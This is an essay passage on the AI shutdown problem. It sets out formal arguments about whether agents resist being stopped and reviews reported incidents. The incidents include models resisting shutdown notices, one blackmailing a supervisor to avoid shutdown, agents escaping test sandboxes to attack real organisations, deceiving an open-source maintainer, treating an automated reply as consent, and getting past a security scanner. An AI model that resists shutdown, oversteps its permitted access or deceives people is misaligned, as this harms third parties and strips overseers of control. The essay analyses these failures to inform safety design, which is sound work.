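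Suppose the wholesaler's agent values a finished folder at 10 and a half-finished one at 4, and that f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Leaving the interrupt key alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. Causing a press has an expected value of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, and preventing one has an expected value of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. Preventing a press is therefore the agent's best option, and it would still be the best if the half-finished folder were worth 9.99.

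Taken alone, this theorem amounts to the near-truism that an agent with a preference about the button will act on it. Thornley's second theorem is more informative because it addresses how often agents will have such a preference. It adds an assumption called completeness, which means that given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. In his example, an agent discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. A short run can yield anything from 0 to 5 facts, and so can a long run, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent ranks a short run with 3 facts equal to a long run with 2, it must prefer that short run to a long run with 1 fact, and must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so in at least 30 of the 36 pairs the agent has a preference, and with it a reason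 to tamper with the button.

The first theorem doesn't account for the effort of tampering. In the example above, the agent would leave the key alone if blocking it took 3 points' worth of work. The third theorem shows that patience can lead an agent to tamper despite the effort. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, a minimal requirement for being useful, and is indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after an idle day. It will give up today's 50 facts to postpone its shutdown so that it can find 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent will give up even more to postpone shutdown.

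Thornley thinks the obvious response, dropping the third assumption and training agents to dislike tampering, can be at most part of the solution. Training might make agents averse to the methods of tampering that the trainers thought of, but not to others, such as misleading arguments, decoy buttons or copies that ignore the shutdown command. The aversion might also be too weak to stop an agent with an unusually good opportunity to tamper. He claims only that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either failure, not that either will happen.

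### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness, a condition that rules out what decision theorists call preferential gaps. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician has such a gap, and will probably still be torn if one job pays a pound more. If they ranked the two jobs exactly equal, they would take whichever one paid the extra pound.

The proposal, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes it, is that the agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long. But all 36 pairs of a short and a long run would be gaps, so it would have no preference between being stopped earlier and being stopped later.

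Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) have trained agents on this principle in gridworlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. Their reward scheme encourages the agent to vary the length of its games at random. They score agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths. With two lengths, it is 1, the maximum, for an even split and 0.47 for a nine-to-one split. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

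So training can produce this pattern of choice, at least in a small world. But an agent that decides at random whether to delay its own shutdown will delay it half the time, which is not what the wholesaler's manager wants from her interrupt key. The argument for safety has to rely on the effort that blocking the key takes. Suppose it takes as much work as one price list. If the agent leaves the key alone, it will finish 20 lists in a short run and 50 in a long one. If it blocks the key, it will finish 19 in a short run and 49 in a long one. Leaving the key alone is better for each length, so an agent that compares its options length by length will do that, however much blocking would raise the chance of a long run. Preference gaps between single runs do not guarantee that the agent compares gambles in this way, so the designers have to ensure that it does, and that tampering always reduces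 the work it can finish in a run of a given length.

### Five objectives in place of one

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, blames resistance to shutdown on giving an agent a single reward to maximise. His no-go proposition concerns worlds where shutting down yields zero reward for ever, one available action rewires the agent's reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward, and the reward function scores some catastrophic states highly. He concludes that no single reward can meet, across all such worlds, all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. The agent must halt on command, not prevent the button from being pressed, not cause it to be pressed, build only successors that obey, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

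With a discount of 0.9 and genuine rewards of at most 1 per step, honest work earns at most 10 in total. Shutting down earns nothing, and rewiring the reward to 2.1 per step earns 21, so the agent rewires itself and keeps running. This result depends heavily on the premises. The proposition fixes the value of shutdown at 0, although the indifference proposal adjusts that value. It also assumes that the agent judges the rewiring by the new reward. An agent that judged it by its present goal would see no gain. The proposition is therefore a good warning about simple reward maximisers, but it does not cover every agent with a single goal.

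Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: wait for the human's decision, keep the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. He calls the ranking lexicographic, meaning that a lower objective matters only when the higher ones are tied. The agent actually maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, with gaps between the weights large enough to have the same effect on the choices that matter.

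For example, a task might be worth between −10 and 10, with weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. These weights satisfy his conditions if any irreversible effect incurs the full penalty. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting without permission scores −1. Waiting gives the higher total even if everything else goes as badly as possible when the agent waits and perfectly when it acts without permission. In the first case, the agent lies, causes the maximum irreversible effect and gets the worst task result, for a total of 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10. In the second, the total is −43 + 22 + 10 = −11.

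The arithmetic works because the task's value has an upper limit, without which no finite weight would be enough. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for utilities that allow infinite differences. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of interruptibility and agent governance, they hold that the gap needed to rule out evading shutdown "should be infinitely larger" than what the task can offer.

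The remedy runs into the limits of human review, because the best policy in Nayebi's one-step game is to ask permission every time. Over many steps, the guarantee also weakens, and the remedy faces the same conflict between patience and shutdown that Thornley found. At a discount factor of one half or more, the designer can't meet the proof's conditions with larger weights alone and must also limit the size of the rewards. Below one half, a reward seven steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, and the proof's upper limit on the probability of failure more than doubles with each further step.

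### What a request changes

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Thornley's theorem but disputes the inference that it would be hard to build competent agents that people could shut down before an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. He requires such an agent to halt on request when its actions would lead to such a catastrophe, and not to try to prevent the request. He drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent about to do terrible harm perhaps ought to encourage one.

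Thorstad's central example is his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but drops it when Thorstad asks. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat it, but its preference conditional on the request is to obey. Thorstad argues that the theorem describes only unconditional preferences, because nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to stop. He adds a request to the model, before the agent decides what to do about the button, and two things change.

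A request to stop first changes the agent's beliefs because, as in the off-switch game, it is evidence that carrying on may end badly. Suppose the earlier agent, which values a finished folder at 10 and a half-finished one at 4, values a disaster at −500. If the request raises the probability of disaster to p, carrying on is worth 10(1 − p) − 500p, which is less than 4 once p exceeds about 1.2%. A credible warning could easily raise p above that level.

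The request also becomes part of the history that the agent evaluates. An agent that cares about human preferences will distinguish tampering with the button from tampering with it after somebody has asked the agent to stop. The agent then violates Thornley's third assumption, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

The argument about beliefs is sound, but it weakens as the stakes fall. If the worst outcome is losing some contracts, valued at −20, the request has to raise the probability of that loss above 20% before the agent would rather stop. A request from a manager who sometimes interrupts the agent because she wants lunch may not be strong enough evidence. The agent must also agree with her about what counts as a loss, which is the difficulty Carey raised against the off-switch game.

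Thornley's side has a better answer, which concerns timing. In Thorstad's model, the agent chooses after the request. A dog that obeys whenever somebody asks, but would still rather eat, has a reason to take the food behind a hedge before anyone can ask. Soares and colleagues began with a simple pair of scores that rewarded the agent for finishing the task unless someone asked it to stop, and then for stopping. The flaw was that this gave the agent an incentive to influence whether the order came. Thorstad sees that this matters, since he requires that agents not prevent requests, but a preference for obeying requests doesn't give an agent a reason not to prevent them. For that, the agent has to care about what people would want if they knew what it was doing, which is much closer to full alignment.

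Thorstad replies to worries of this kind that an agent can fall short of full alignment without being so indifferent to people that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. He is right that Thornley's theorem doesn't show that agents are that indifferent, and that anyone who uses it to predict catastrophe needs a further argument. But Thornley asks what would make us sure that an agent will leave the button alone, and a lack of proof that the agent is dangerous doesn't make us sure.

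### Does training leave everything open?

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) makes another argument for resistance, based on training. It considers an agent that has learned a reward function under which its behaviour in training was the best possible. Many reward functions meet this condition, because training gives no information about the rewards of states that the agent never visited. The paper assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them.

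The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or move to one of several states that it can keep returning to. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of those other states produces a new function that fits the training equally well. A sufficiently patient agent that has learned the new function will not shut down. With nine such states, every function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so the probability of shutdown is at most one in ten.

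Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal probability. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time can steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. The number of bad options doesn't make walking away unlikely, because the person has already learned about theft and snakes. He argues that current models also learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, because knowing what most rearrangements of an agent's values would lead to does little to predict what this agent will do.

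The objection succeeds against the assumption of equal probability, but some of the argument still holds under a weaker one. Suppose training makes each function that favours shutdown ten times as likely as each of its nine alternatives. The limit on the probability of shutdown then rises from 10% to 10/19, or about 53%. If the factor is a hundred, it rises to about 92%. The limit therefore depends a good deal on how strongly training favours obedience in new situations, which neither side has measured. Thorstad grants that it may be worth giving models far more experience of shutdown requests in training.

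*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) partly supports him. Suppose that in a tested setting every policy close enough to optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. The paper proves that in a sufficiently similar setting, policies somewhat closer to optimal will shut down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided that they don't "play dead". A policy plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change in the setting can produce an agent that never shuts down. The proof also assumes that we know the reward the agent is pursuing, which Krakovna and Kramar think training leaves uncertain.

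### The price of not caring how long one runs

Finally, Thorstad argues that fear of resistance has led researchers to remedies that make agents worse at their work. He compares the agent with preference gaps to a man who reasons that he should never pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be better off with the money. The man forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can in a run of any given length but ignores its own influence on that length.

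Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred. An ordinary agent presses the button that extends the game and collects a hundred. A perfectly neutral agent plays short and long games equally often and averages 50.5. Both have a perfect Usefulness score, because each collects as many coins as the length of each game allows. The gap between their averages grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

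In the wholesaler's office this loss may be acceptable, because the manager decides how long the agent runs and the agent would still work as well as possible in that time. She can also give it another day. The objection is stronger when the agent has to keep itself running, such as a delivery robot that recharges its own battery or a monitoring program that renews its own server, because those decisions shouldn't be left to chance. A designer might limit the gaps to shutdowns that people order, but the agent would then have to distinguish an order from a flat battery. It would also have to recognise attempts to evade an order, and Thornley doubts we can reliably train agents to use such complicated concepts.

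### What the interrupt key has to rest on

If Thorstad is right, a runtime can rely on the agent's dispositions for much of what makes it stop. The runtime should then deliver the manager's order in plain words and include her reason, since the reason is what changes the agent's beliefs. An interrupt key that sends only a signal leaves the reason out. His argument is weakest for small, unexplained stops, which are most of the stops a manager orders, and a runtime has to handle those too.

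If Thornley is right, stopping an agent must depend either on unusual preferences, which researchers have so far produced in small worlds, or on the stopping mechanism. His first theorem applies only if the agent can change the probability of a press. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is safe to switch off because it cannot interfere. A kernel that keeps an agent away from the key is meant to put it in the same position, where trying to prevent a press, trying to cause one and doing nothing all have the same effect.

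Although a kernel protects the key, the agent can still sway the manager's judgement with a reassuring report. The mechanism removes that influence only when stopping the agent does not depend on what it tells her.

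## What models did when told to stop, and when nobody told them

Thornley and Thorstad disagree about what capable agents would do if somebody tried to stop them. Experiments and accidents with real models now provide some evidence. In some cases a person or a program told the model to stop. In others the model had to notice a reason to stop on its own, such as that the company it was attacking in an exercise actually existed.

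An agent can fail to stop for four reasons, and each needs a different fix. Suppose the wholesaler's agent deletes the live contracts. Its instructions may have been unclear, because the manager wrote "clear out everything old" in the morning and "careful with the legal stuff" at noon. It may have mistaken the live folder for a practice copy. It may have correctly identified the files as live contracts but not treated that as a reason to stop. Or it may have treated that as a reason to stop but given more weight to clearing the folder.

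### A notice that the next step would be the last

Shutdown resistance is behaviour that prevents or delays a shutdown someone has ordered or announced. Thorstad describes what he considers the most comprehensive study of it, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems. Each model ran a small program to fetch its next problem. Partway through, it received a notice that running the program again would start a shutdown script and deactivate the model. Schlatter and colleagues counted a run as resistance if the model answered later problems, since an obedient model would have been off by then. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

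As Thorstad points out, this is not very surprising, since the models had been told to finish the problems and nothing suggested that a shutdown would do more than interrupt them. The results with reworded instructions are more informative. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When told to comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

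Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the orders were unclear. They built their own version of the test and ran each wording 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when it had no instruction about shutdown and in 84% when it was told to allow the shutdown.

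They then changed the instruction to give shutdown priority over everything else and to explain that the way to comply was to keep asking for problems. They had noticed that Gemini sometimes took no action because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, so part of the apparent disobedience was a failed attempt to comply. With the new wording, Gemini complied in every run. The effect also disappeared in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs.

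Two variations test whether the models were trying to survive. In one, the shutdown notice included a statement that a newer model would replace the current one, which would be wiped. In the other, the model had the original, vaguer instructions, but the shutdown came only after it had handed in its answers. A drive to survive should produce resistance in both cases, but all three models complied every time. A conflict between two orders explains this better, because the instructions in the first variation made clear which order took priority, and in the second the task was already finished when the shutdown came. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests confusion, since in a third of its failures under the original wording it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

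Schlatter and colleagues don't claim that the models have a drive to survive either. They attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task, so the remaining dispute is over how much of it clear wording removes. The rerun leaves part of that question open because it did not include Grok 4, the model that kept resisting after a fairly clear order. Grok 4 was told to accept shutdown even if it could not finish the task, which leaves little room for misunderstanding, and it disregarded the instruction two times out of three. Most likely the model processed the order but gave the task more weight, although a model that treated the whole episode as a puzzle could behave the same way.

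Even with perfect scores across 500 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, so a company that stopped its agents a thousand times a week might see six failures a week. All these runs also used one kind of task, and nothing was at stake except some maths problems.

The explanation matters to the wholesaler mainly because it determines the repair. If unclear wording caused the resistance, she can rewrite the instruction, but only for the kinds of stop she foresees. Thornley's first theorem applies even to an agent that has no drive to survive and simply prefers a finished folder. An agent that sets this preference aside because of an instruction may act on it again in a situation the instruction doesn't cover.

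Another experiment Thorstad recounts is harder to explain by unclear orders. Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 a set of fictional e-mails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same priorities. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up. But nobody had ordered the model to accept its shutdown, so the experiment doesn't show whether a clear order would have prevented the blackmail.

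All these models are now old. OpenAI has followed GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports on a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. A test that found no failures in a newer model would need the same caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh it against evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated.

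### Models told that nothing was real

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

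Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. The statement about internet access was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, and neither company knew it was false.

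The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried out all four runs against one company, whose name matched the fictional target's. In all four, its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but this never led it to stop. In two, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Early in the run, it had reasoned that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for its secure connections and the machines' date was in 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. When outside systems began to install the package, the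 model took them for scripted actors.

The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to. Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner.

The research model's run is the clearest case of a model acting on wrong facts, because it stopped once it had them right. Opus 4.7 had the central fact right but did not treat it as a reason to stop. In the two runs where it decided that the real company was part of the exercise, though, it may have made a different factual error about what it had permission to attack.

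Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It appears to have had a reason to stop but falsely believed that the reason didn't apply. That belief also allowed it to continue, though, and the model never reconsidered it despite thin evidence. If its drive to finish the task made the evidence look sufficient, the task had in effect outweighed the reason to stop, and correcting the date would not have helped for long. The model's written reasoning is consistent with both explanations. Anthropic considers the persistence a fault whatever the model believed, and plans more training on it.

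Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that doesn't show that models rarely fail to stop, because most of the runs may never have brought a model near a real system. Nor do the six cases show that models fail five times out of six, because the count leaves out any run in which a model reached the internet, saw that it was real and stopped in time, which would not have been an incident.

In September Anthropic reported on a wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. The report covered four incidents, one more than in July, and the search found no others of similar severity. In all four, the instructions falsely stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access.

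Anthropic regards the July incidents as more a failure of the harness and its operators than of the models' alignment. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. Anthropic is judging its own products, but the false instruction does explain a good deal. An agent can't be expected to recognise a stop condition when its operators have told it that the condition can't arise. If the wholesaler's set-up labels the live folder "backup copy", the agent has a good excuse for the first deletion, but a weaker one once it has opened a file and found yesterday's signature.

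Anthropic also notes that the newest of the three models behaved best. With three models in three different exercises, this could be progress or chance.

### Real people taken for part of the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

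Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

There is less independent evidence than these shares suggest. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort, so the nine runs are not nine separate decisions to cross the boundary.

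In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The agents' instructions were partly unclear. According to OpenAI, they named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not say how the agents could use the open internet. They also did not forbid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought a ban on deception necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe there was no solution within the permitted scope.

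This doesn't explain everything, because AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had all it needed to solve the task properly. The list of permitted networks also gave some indication that other networks were off limits. Similarly, a manager who lists the folders an agent may tidy would expect it to leave a neighbouring company's folders alone without being told to.

Sources disagree about what the agent believed about its targets. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which Mythos 5 judged it more likely that the year was 2026 and that GitHub, the platform hosting the project, was "genuinely real". Yet it apparently still treated the developers there as part of the test. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit that studies AI's capabilities and dangers, who sees "apparent awareness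 that it was targeting a real person". AISI describes the evidence as mixed and can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

AISI's caution seems right. An agent that believes GitHub is real may still think the people answering on it are hired participants. When somebody challenged the agent's code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It could have done this knowing that it was deceiving a stranger, or while playing an attacker in what it took for a realistic exercise. The case therefore doesn't show whether the agent had the facts wrong, or had them right and didn't treat them as a reason to stop. AISI returned to the case in October 2026 and now lists that analysis as an investigation of alignment failures, which suggests that it doesn't attribute everything to the set-up.

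### A clearer boundary and an automatic reply

In September AISI tested whether newer OpenAI models would do something similar in a full simulation with no access to live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The cyber filters were again off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model had first received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for another route.

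AISI then changed the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems. Even then, according to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed an attack on simulated internet targets. An unclear boundary may therefore have caused some of the attacks, but not all of them. The July accidents could not provide this kind of evidence, which comes from changing the instructions and repeating the test.

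Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. According to Help Net Security, it did so even in runs where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking suggests that the model had identified something that required a person's consent. An automatic reply doesn't give that consent, so these runs come close to cases where the model recognised a reason to stop and then judged that other reasons outweighed it. In other runs, Punto Informatico reports, it argued that the attack was not dangerous or not forbidden, so it may not have recognised a reason to stop at all.

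However, Astra may have correctly guessed that it was in a simulation, which AISI names as the main limitation of its results. The 29.2% therefore can't be used to estimate what Astra would do to a real project, though AISI thinks it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The automatic reply is the most useful detail for a safety runtime. The wholesaler's agent may email the manager while she is at lunch to ask whether it can delete a contract. If her mail system replies that she trusts the agent's judgement, that reply looks like consent. A runtime should hold the action until a person has decided, and should not let the model determine whether a reply counts as approval.

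### A model that kept trying

The limits of a model's environment can also act as a stop condition. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they worked. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

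In one test, the model improved the training of a small language model. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post results to GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox was supposed to block access to GitHub, but after an hour of searching the model found a weakness that let it through.

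This case resembles the maths problems because the two instructions conflicted. But the word "only" resolved the conflict, and the blocked connection was further evidence of what the user wanted. Unclear instructions can explain why the model tried to post to GitHub, but they are a poor explanation for why it spent an hour getting past the block.

The earlier models' good behaviour also looks less reassuring on a closer reading. OpenAI says they were less persistent, failed to find weaknesses, and gave up on posting to GitHub. They may have stopped because they had run out of ideas. If so, a runtime that relied on their habit of returning to the user would have been relying on their lack of ability, and the next model might be more capable.

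In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way past the scanner and said so openly, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Of all these cases, this one best supports the view that a model saw a reason to stop and decided that other reasons outweighed it, since it knew what the scanner was for. But a model that announces what it is doing may regard the scanner as a technical nuisance, like a slow connection, rather than as a prohibition. If so, the model had its facts right but didn't recognize the reason to stop.

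OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, a problem that none of the four explanations covers well. A clear instruction can lose its influence within hours, which is the failure that Li and colleagues' persistence requirement is meant to exclude. OpenAI reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole run, can pause it and alerts the user. It then re-ran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on a machine. The command timed out, so the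 severity was low in terms of outcome. OpenAI also notes that a re-run doesn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, so a re-run without misbehaviour is weak evidence that a safeguard works. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed.

### How to tell the failures apart

Much of this sorting depends on what the models wrote while they worked, which is what Ng and colleagues call soft evidence. A better method is to change one thing at a time and rerun the case, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did with the maths problems.

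Suppose the wholesaler's agent has deleted live contracts in a test. The tester first makes the order unambiguous. If the agent now leaves the contracts alone, the original wording was the problem. If it doesn't, she also tells it, truthfully and with proof, that the folder is live. If the agent then stops, it had been wrong about the facts. If it carries on, she adds that live contracts are a reason to stop. If that stops the agent, it had missed the reason, and if it still carries on, it has given something else more weight.

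The last step is the least certain, because the added sentence is both an explanation and a new order. For example, Grok 4's resistance fell from 67% to 2% when the instruction became more emphatic. The emphasis might have made the order clearer to the model, or it might have made the order outweigh the task.

The method is also hard to apply where it matters most, because nobody can responsibly use a real company to test whether a model will stop. In a simulation, the model is told falsely that the company is real, and a capable model may notice. The July incidents involved real targets, but they were accidents and included no such comparison.

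A runtime can correct an unclear order or a wrong fact by giving the agent better information, but this helps much less when the agent already has the information and carries on. External limits apply in either case, and AISI concludes that containment should not rely on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. AISI is now restricting internet access in these tests and adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. In July, its general security monitoring raised the alarm on the fourth day of the activity, and staff ended every run within an hour. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover it until July. Neither of the two companies it had been able to reach by then had noticed anything.

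## What it means to recognise that one must stop

In July, one model concluded that its target was real and stopped, while another reached the same conclusion and carried on. The second may still have "recognised" in some sense that it had to stop, because the word covers at least four abilities, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

Suppose the wholesaler's order database contains 300 customer records whose names begin with TEST. A programmer created them two years ago to try out the software, and the manager asks the agent to delete them. The manager doesn't know that a salesman has since reused some of them for real customers. After deleting 120 records, the agent opens one that shows a payment from this morning.

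The agent detects a signal if it registers the payment as out of the ordinary, which a single line of code could do. It classifies the situation correctly if it concludes that the record belongs to a real customer. It understands why this calls for stopping if it connects that fact to the order the customer would lose and to the manager's only reason for the instruction, her belief that nobody needed the records. Finally, it acts on that reason if it stops because of it.

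Classifying and grasping lead to the same behaviour here but to different behaviour in new cases. An agent that has only learned that a payment means a record is live will delete a record with no payment but an open complaint. An agent that grasps the reason will keep that record and delete one whose only payment was a programmer's one-penny test of the card reader.

A system can also stop with very little of this. A runtime that halts whenever a record contains an unexpected field only detects a signal. That may be enough to protect the customer, but the runtime will also halt over the one-penny test.

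### What training in stopping can teach

Suppose developers train the agent on 10,000 cases, and it learns to stop in exactly the right ones. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who writes down the even numbers correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke gives a more precise version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defines an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added a number of 57 or more, all their past answers fit this operation as well as they fit addition.

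The rule "stop at live records" has similar rivals. One is "stop at live records unless their names begin with TEST", which gives the same answer in every training case if no live record in training had such a name. The number of rivals is enormous. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a situation, there are 1,048,576 kinds of situation, and 10,000 training cases do not include more than a million of them. Each way of labelling those unseen kinds "stop" or "carry on" gives a different rule that fits the training cases perfectly.

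One reply is that learners don't treat all these rules alike. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, which makes addition a better candidate for what we mean than Kripke's operation. Trained networks also favour some patterns over others, so most of the bizarre alternatives are not a practical concern. But a rule that is natural for the learner can still be wrong. "A record with TEST in its name is a test record" is simple and nearly always right, but a system that used it to delete test records would also delete real customers' records with TEST in their names.

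Kripke also asks what makes one continuation of a rule correct, which is a more basic question than how to predict what the agent will do. The correct continuation can't be whatever the agent is disposed to do, since the agent could then never make a mistake. Kripke finds an answer in Wittgenstein, which is that members of a community check and correct each other's use of the rule. This is a reason to keep correction available after a runtime's training ends, since somebody has to be able to interrupt the system when it misapplies a rule, as a teacher would interrupt Wittgenstein's pupil, who is told to add 2 and writes 1,004 after 1,000.

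### Whether it matters that the system understands

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese. He receives questions in Chinese, follows an English rulebook for matching symbols, and returns answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man runs the program without understanding Chinese. On this view, an agent that stops at a live customer record may not understand what a customer is.

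Daniel Dennett thought the story misleads us by making the rulebook seem simple. A program that could keep up such a conversation would need vast and well-organised knowledge of the world, and he saw no reason to deny that the whole system understands. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he argues that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. Searle answered the claim about the whole system by saying that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand no Chinese.

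The customer keeps her order whichever of them is right, as long as the agent stops in the right cases. But those include cases nobody has tested, where the agent's reason for stopping matters. Dennett can accept this, because anyone who treats an agent that only reacts to payments as caring about customers will soon predict its behaviour wrongly. A runtime's designer needs to know whether the agent's stopping depends on the feature that makes stopping right, and she can investigate that without settling whether anything in the machine understands.

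### An order as a special kind of reason

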